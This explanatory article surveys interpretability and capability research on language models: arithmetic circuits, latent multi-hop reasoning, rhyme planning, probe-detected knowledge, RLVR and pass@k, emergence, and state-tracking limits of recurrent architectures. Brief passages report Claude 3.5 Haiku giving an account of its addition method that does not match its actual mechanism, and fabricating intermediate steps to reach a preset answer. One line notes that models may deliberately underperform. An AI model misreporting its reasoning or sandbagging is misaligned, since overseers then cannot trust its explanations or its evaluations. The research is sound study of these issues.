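| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next best, and adding k = 2 widens the gap to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the gap for k = 1 alone would be only 0.0015, so the network needs several values of k to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours.

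Nanda's team tracked the rotation method through training and found that it developed steadily while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers. So for part of its training, the network contained a general method that its answers to new sums did not show.

### A patchwork for ordinary addition

That network did only modular addition. Sums make up a small part of a language model's training text, so training puts less pressure on it to learn one exact method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a single algorithm in several open models, including Llama 3 8B, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to narrow numerical patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron computes the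 sum, but usually more of them raise the probability of the right answer than of any other number.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a more organised patchwork in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the graph estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then a sum near 92. A second path works only on the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

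This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. Like many people, the model has memorised the single-digit addition table, but it doesn't seem to carry the 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in school. They traced the answer from that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

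The last-digit features are also more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. In academic citations, a journal's volume number often comes before the year. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can predict that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted this year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses one small table wherever a text requires addition, though it has no single formula like the one in Nanda's network.

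### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the model can recall two facts in sequence before it writes anything. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It might recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

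To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed parts of it in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The model must have used the state to find the capital.

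These cases show that the mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their replacement model had 30 million features but left part of the original activations unexplained, and they put this part into the graphs as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs also leave out changes in attention, and a crucial step seemed to depend on such a change in another of their cases, where the model gives the opposite of "small".

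Some of the checks are also less independent than they look. The intervention method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects on earlier features will match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

### Joining facts learned separately

To test how far models can reason without writing out intermediate steps, researchers ask "two-hop" questions, where answering one question requires first answering another, and have the model answer immediately. Tests that use real facts are hard to interpret because a model may give the right answer without working through both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the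 year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because the country often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions where the person and the answer might have occurred together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They then tested whether the models could answer the combined question for the other 243 chains, after learning each of the two facts separately.

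The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the right answers was about the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so there was no sign of even a slight preference for the right city.

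The failure doesn't seem to come from the network storing the facts in the wrong order. Information passes through the layers once, so the model has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the first dozen or so layers of Llama on the marriages and only the next dozen on the birthplaces, but accuracy stayed at chance.

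They also added a loss term that pushed the activations at layer 10 towards "Hay", the middle person, when the question mentioned Russ's spouse. The model learned to represent the middle person for the chains it had trained on but not for new ones.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse*, had a subtitle stating that language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The later version describes three conditions in which models did succeed:

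- Both facts appeared in the same training document. Russ and Showing then occurred together, so the model may have learned a direct link between them.
- Both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains. The model could then find them with attention and didn't need to recall either from its weights.
- One fact was invented and the other was real. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked about that person's favourite language.

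The third condition is the most informative, because no document could have linked the invented person to the answer. Across 63 kinds of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both. So when it could recall both facts, it combined them correctly a little under a third of the time.

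Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails because it learns the middle item in two separate roles. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ married, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born, but nothing in the training requires the two representations to match. Writing "Hay" down removes the difficulty because the word then goes back in as an input. This could also explain why Scala works better, since ordinary text mentions it thousands of times in both roles, but the researchers did not test that and say the result surprised them.

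### Two and three hops from memory

The models in that study are now old. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models available at the end of 2025 on questions about real facts. One of his two-hop questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He chose combinations of facts that people are unlikely to have written about, with enough possible answers that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

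| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

Gemini correctly answered a three-hop question about the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% with two hops to 34% with three, so if each extra hop had the same chance of success, it would get about 19% with four. The drop to near chance looks more like a limit on the number of consecutive steps than a steady rate of error, although the longer questions also combine different kinds of facts.

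The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops, and Gemini scored 46% on two and 18% on three. The filler contains no information, but it gives the transformer extra positions at which to compute. These don't allow more steps in sequence, because the answer still passes through the same number of layers. They might instead let the model attempt the same recall several times in parallel.

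Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini are much worse at recalling facts in sequence than at recalling two facts side by side. On questions that ask for the sum of two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 89.0%. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number was that sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. But when he gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, it followed chains of two and three hops perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. Its main difficulty is therefore recalling one fact from its weights and immediately using it to recall another.

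The results for Gemini are less certain than those for Claude. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted a response as wrong if it came with any reasoning. He thinks there is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service showing it. Newer models also don't always do better, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5 on the hop questions.

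These scores measure answers, but researchers can now also look for the intermediate steps. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes how the unstated intermediate values in multi-step problems appear in a small part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, made up of directions tied to words the model is disposed to say.

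### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the hop tests, the model computes something it needs immediately, but to write a rhyming couplet it may have to choose a word several words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

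The features affected the whole line. They contributed to the word "like", because a comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about a "powerful habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", at different positions. The last word changed only when they injected it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

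The injections show that the model can write towards a word it is given, but not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the others, they can't tell whether the model had no plan or their features failed to capture it.

### Planning in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, but three groups published related tests on open models in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out what such a test should establish. Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations is not enough. A model that recites 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but no plan. They require an internal representation of the future word or concept that meets two conditions:

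1. Forward planning: it causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
2. Backward planning: it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The simplest case of backward planning is choosing one word to fit the next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word after that should be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was correct.

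The models had features for "accountant" at the word "is". Suppressing such features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models much better at it, so those models had part of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features work partly through intermediate features for choosing the article, rather than only by resembling "an" in the model's vocabulary.

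Couplets gave a different result. The largest Qwen model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuits mostly showed little preparation at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line. Changing the features for that sound could change the final rhyme, so the first condition held.

To test the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen compared the lines a model wrote with and without a new rhyme sound injected. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete it, with the new sound injected in both cases. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme when writing the altered line, it should have found a suitable word more often after that line than after the original. It found one about equally often after both. Some exceptions occurred over short distances, where a feature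 for "night" led the larger models to write "in the night".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They reach a more positive conclusion, that this kind of planning is universal and present even in the smallest models. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B then wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing", so both the rhyme and the words before it changed.

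They also took second lines that models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete them. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The poem's subject could explain part of this, since a couplet that begins with darkness at night is likely to end with "light" whether or not the model planned the word.

A further difficulty is that Maar and colleagues chose, for each model, the position and layer with the strongest effect, which could be the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there amounts to changing the word the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvises its line and looks back at that word only when it reaches the rhyme would also respond to this change.

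Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separately tested the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break after it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They took activations from a couplet whose first line ended in "fear", for example, and patched them into one whose first line ended in "fright". Patching the last word usually changed the rhyme, except in the smallest models. Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In that model, the effect shifted from the last word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62.

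Five attention heads carried most of this information from the word to the line break, and patching the path through them gave the new rhyme 57% of the time. The numbers are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models is large. Patching every layer at once at the line break changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model.

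Size alone can't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, yet changing its activations at the line break had almost no effect. The same was true of the largest Qwen model. In both models, probes could still predict the coming rhyme, and did so better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break.

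### Weak and strong planning

A word is a plan in a weak sense if the model represents it in advance and it affects what the model writes. Claude's "rabbit" qualifies because it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and so do the Qwen features behind "an accountant". Most of the couplets in open models show less planning. The model usually stores a constraint, such as the sound "-ight", and may not choose a word that satisfies it until it needs one.

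Claude's line also involves more than breadcrumbs, where information about later text is only a by-product of predicting the next token. Changing "rabbit" changes the words leading up to the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as considering alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but the evidence for that is weaker. Both words could be active because they rhyme with "grab it", without the model working out what line each would need or which would be better.

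To show planning in a stronger sense, researchers would have to find representations of the steps that lead to each option and show that the model chooses by comparing where those steps lead. They would then need to change the predicted result of one option and see the choice change. Studies of chess networks have looked for this kind of look-ahead, but the couplet experiments did not test for it. It would also help to know whether a model can revise a plan when something unexpected appears mid-line.

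The best evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work backwards over more than a few words comes from a different task, in which it was supposed to solve a problem in writing. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where the model already had a target answer, worked backwards from it and made up an intermediate value that would lead there. The written steps therefore looked like a calculation, although the answer was set before the model wrote them.

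Hanna and Ameisen think that planning emerges slowly because it is hard to learn and ordinary training does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model predicts the next word from there. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own output, so if it writes "a", it has to continue from "a". This may put more pressure on it to choose the noun first.

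## Knowledge and skills that ordinary testing misses

In games that began with random moves, Karvonen's chess model won far more often once he added a fixed "skill vector" to its activations. It could play better than its ordinary games had shown. Researchers look for such gaps through elicitation, using better prompts, repeated sampling or a little extra training to get better results from a model. They can also look for the answer directly in the activations.

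### Facts that a model can rank but rarely states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score, and calculate:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K is computed with external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and with an internal score, which uses the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher K than every external score.

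The internal score came from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated about 1,000 answers per question, and they added the right answer if it was missing.

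One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
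| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The internal score was higher than every external one for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked whether an answer was true.

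For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is more like recognising a name on a list than recalling it, and it is hard to exploit. Choosing the generated answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it.

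### What the probe might add

To make sure the knowledge wasn't in the probe itself, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. A linear classifier trained that way can't have learned who married a particular person in the test set. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. By the researchers' count, the models gave over 200 different wrong answers to the average question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first.

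However, the probe learned from labelled examples and the external scores did not, so part of the gap may be the benefit of training a scorer. The probe may also have learned to prefer the wording of the Wikidata database, because the right answers in its training data all matched that wording, while the wrong ones were unusual samples from the model. Such a preference would favour the answers that the researchers had added by hand. Running the same probe on an untrained network, as in the controls described earlier, would help to measure this.

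Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to predict whether an answer that a model had just written was wrong. The signal was strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whereas earlier researchers had often looked at the last token. For Mistral's answers to trivia questions, the chance that a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one was 0.85 with a probe at the answer and 0.71 with a probe at the last token. The best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

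These probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, so Orgad and colleagues doubt that models have one general representation of truth. Gekhman and colleagues point out that detecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one, because a probe may only be detecting uncertainty. However, Orgad and colleagues report cases where the activations favoured the right answer but the model kept giving a wrong one.

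### One attempt or a hundred

Skills can be hidden in a simpler way, because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a test with one attempt (pass@1) will record a failure 98% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The usefulness of those extra attempts depends on whether anyone can pick out the right one. A programmer can run unit tests on 100 programs, but there is no comparable check for 100 different legal opinions.

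### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

This measure is central to a dispute about reasoning models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which automatically checks and scores the model's answers to mathematical or programming problems. The training clearly raises pass@1, but people disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

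Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

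A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt, and training raises this to 60% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%. But the trained model can never solve more than half the problems, and the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts per problem.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why training might lose rare solutions. A common training method compares a small group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct solution 85% of the time. The attempts then receive equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from that problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights. The rare solution may disappear before training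 reinforces it. When Zhou kept a model close to its base version on such problems, both pass@1 and pass@256 were higher than with ordinary training.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that, once a model's strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The proof treats training as reweighting strategies the model already has, so it can't rule out training that creates new ones.

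Other evidence suggests that much of the gain from RLVR came from abilities the base model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after RLVR. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But these problems were a poor test of whether RLVR adds new abilities, because the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average.

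Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. RLVR had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained version always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the gain from RLVR. Because the word contains no mathematics, this improvement is a clean example of elicitation.

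Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each answer, but replaced its preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning, though some of the substitutions may have supplied a step that it would have missed. RLVR also seems to do more than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences, because a sampling method that does only that did not consistently improve results on the AIME.

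### Evidence for new solutions

The best-known challenge to Yue's conclusion is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer and reported solutions its base model never reached. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* lists similar claims on both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement from better formatting.

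Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a clearer expansion of reasoning capacity. They found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then used RLVR. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied reasoning that the models had not found, so this is not evidence that RLVR alone can do this. The result fits Yue's finding that distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions) lets a model solve new problems.

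Lucky guesses complicate all these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Guessing probably helps base models more, because their answers vary more. Yue's team checked the reasoning by hand on some of the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from one benchmark, but could confirm only five of seven from the AIME. The programming results showed the same pattern and are more convincing, because a wrong program will hardly ever pass every unit test.

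Whether a solution counts as "never reached" also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. With enough attempts, even random text would contain the solution, so the distinction between adding a skill and surfacing one makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

The choice of task matters too. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way. Reinforcement learning did not give a model the strategy it lacked, but it extended a known strategy from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine. This extension could count as a new skill or as better use of an old one.

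As of October 2026, the evidence supports a weaker version of Yue's claim. RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and sometimes loses rare ones. Longer training may add some new solutions, and training on a teacher's examples adds more. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

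### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so some people concluded that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time will score 0.1%, one at 80% will score 11%, and one at 95% will score 60%. The skill improves steadily, but a graph of the scores stays flat and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get zero on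 100 questions.

This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Schaeffer's team used a very strict threshold to conclude that few metrics showed emergence. For some tasks, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, since a bank transfer with nine of ten digits right still goes to the wrong account. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows that suggestion and reports abrupt changes in internal measures during training. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes sudden emergence as contested.

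An ability can also develop before ordinary tests of a model's outputs reveal it. Park and colleagues, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), studied diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture step by step. By intervening on the networks' activations during training, they could bring out skills that normal prompts did not yet produce. They compare this to the difference between competence and performance in people. Nanda's addition network similarly developed its general method while its answers to new sums were still poor.

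### What a low score leaves open

A low score may therefore reflect a bad prompt, too few attempts or a metric that gives no credit for partial success, rather than inability. A model may also underperform deliberately.

The base model's rare correct solutions and its better answers after "Alright" came from the same weights as its failures. Such a gap between test results and ability is evidence that the ordinary test was incomplete, and gives no reason to think the model has an ability that lies outside the trained network.

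## State-space and recurrent models

Elicitation can't bring out an ability that a network's architecture rules out. For transformers, the best-studied limit of this kind is on how many sequential steps they can take before producing a token. Many recent recurrent models have the same limit, although they seem well placed to escape it because they read text in order and update a memory at each token.

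### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, the ball ends up in position 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 3. Averaging the moves, as the transformers trained on grid walks did, doesn't work here because it ignores their order.

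Following 1,024 swaps of the cups one at a time takes 1,024 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, leaving 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on, until one remains after ten rounds. Doubling the swaps to 2,048 adds an eleventh round, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes this limit in terms of circuits. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates at most polynomial in that length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. Earlier work had shown that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits it uses for each value grows at most logarithmically with input length.

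Tracking five cups through any series of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in NC¹ can be converted into this one. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most experts believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰.

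The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so a deep enough transformer can still follow 1,000 swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that when chess moves are written only as start and end squares, tracking the board is as hard as tracking the cups. This is consistent with the accurate board in Karvonen's chess model, because real games are short. Standard notation also includes the piece, which may make tracking easier.

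### A memory of fixed size

A state-space model replaces attention with a state h, which it updates at every token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, Aₜ determines what happens to the old state, and Bₜ what the model adds to it. If the state is one number and Aₜ is always 0.9, a stored value of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten tokens. Mamba, the best-known family of these models, computes Aₜ from the current token, so it can keep the value through unimportant words and erase it when the subject changes.

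Because the update is linear, two updates in a row are equivalent to a single linear update. During training, software can therefore combine updates in pairs, as with the swaps of the cups, instead of processing tokens one by one.

A recurrent layer's state stays the same size as the text gets longer, whereas attention stores information about every earlier token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that one full attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters takes between 128 and 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens, depending on the type of attention. Their recurrent layer takes 1.05 MiB at any length.

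The gain in speed also depends on length. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) timed their model against a small Llama transformer running on optimised software. At 512 tokens, the two took about the same time to process a prompt and generate text. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took about seven times as long, although it was still faster at processing the prompt alone.

### Recurrent models with the transformer's limit

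Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that common state-space models are also confined to TC⁰. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor. Many updates then combine into products of ordinary numbers, which are the same in any order and which a fixed-depth circuit can compute. A diagonal matrix can shrink the number that stands for cup 1, but it cannot move that number to cup 3. The proof also covers S4, an earlier model that uses the same A at every token.

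They also trained models on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Each token was one rearrangement, and the model had to give the combined result of the rearrangements so far. A traditional recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, though S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer.

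Those three architectures also needed more layers on an easier task within TC⁰, so the theory doesn't account for all of their difficulty. Part of the problem may be how they learn. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, instead of one update they can repeat.

### Negative eigenvalues and swaps

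Mamba's diagonal factors also lie between 0 and 1, which prevents it from solving an even simpler problem. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A state consisting of a single number can track parity with two rules:

On a 0: hₜ = hₜ₋₁

On a 1: hₜ = 1 − hₜ₋₁

Starting from 0, the bits 1, 1, 0, 1 give the states 1, 0, 0, 1. The second rule multiplies the old state by −1. If the factor were positive or zero, the state would settle or keep growing in one direction over a long run of ones, and a network with limited precision would eventually be unable to distinguish an odd number of ones from an even number.

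In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extend this result to non-diagonal matrices. They prove that a linear recurrent network can't solve parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are positive or zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies vectors in certain directions. When eigenvalues between −1 and 1 were allowed, diagonal models trained on sequences of at most 40 bits went from random guessing to a perfect score on parity for sequences of up to 256 bits.

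Parity is in TC⁰, however, and a diagonal model with negative factors still can't move the ball between cups. DeltaNet, another recurrent architecture, uses a matrix that can:

A = I − βkkᵀ

For each token, DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 that the model computes from the token, and β is a number. Suppose a ball is under the first of two cups, so the state is (1, 0), and k is (1, −1)/√2. If β is 1, the new state is (½, ½), which no longer shows which cup the ball is under. If β is 2, the matrix swaps the two entries and the new state is (0, 1). The original DeltaNet kept β below 1. Doubling the range of β lets the eigenvalue in the direction of k, which is 1 − β, become negative.

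A token that rearranges all five cups at once can require up to four swaps. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network whose matrices are products of these simple matrices can track any system with a finite number of states. DeltaProduct, a later architecture, applies several such updates per token, and RWKV-7 uses a different non-diagonal matrix to gain similar power. Lahoti and colleagues' Mamba-3 rotates pairs of numbers in the state, which gave it a perfect score on parity, where Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. But rotations in a plane, unlike cup swaps, give the same result in any order, and Lahoti and colleagues claim success only on tasks easier than tracking the cups.

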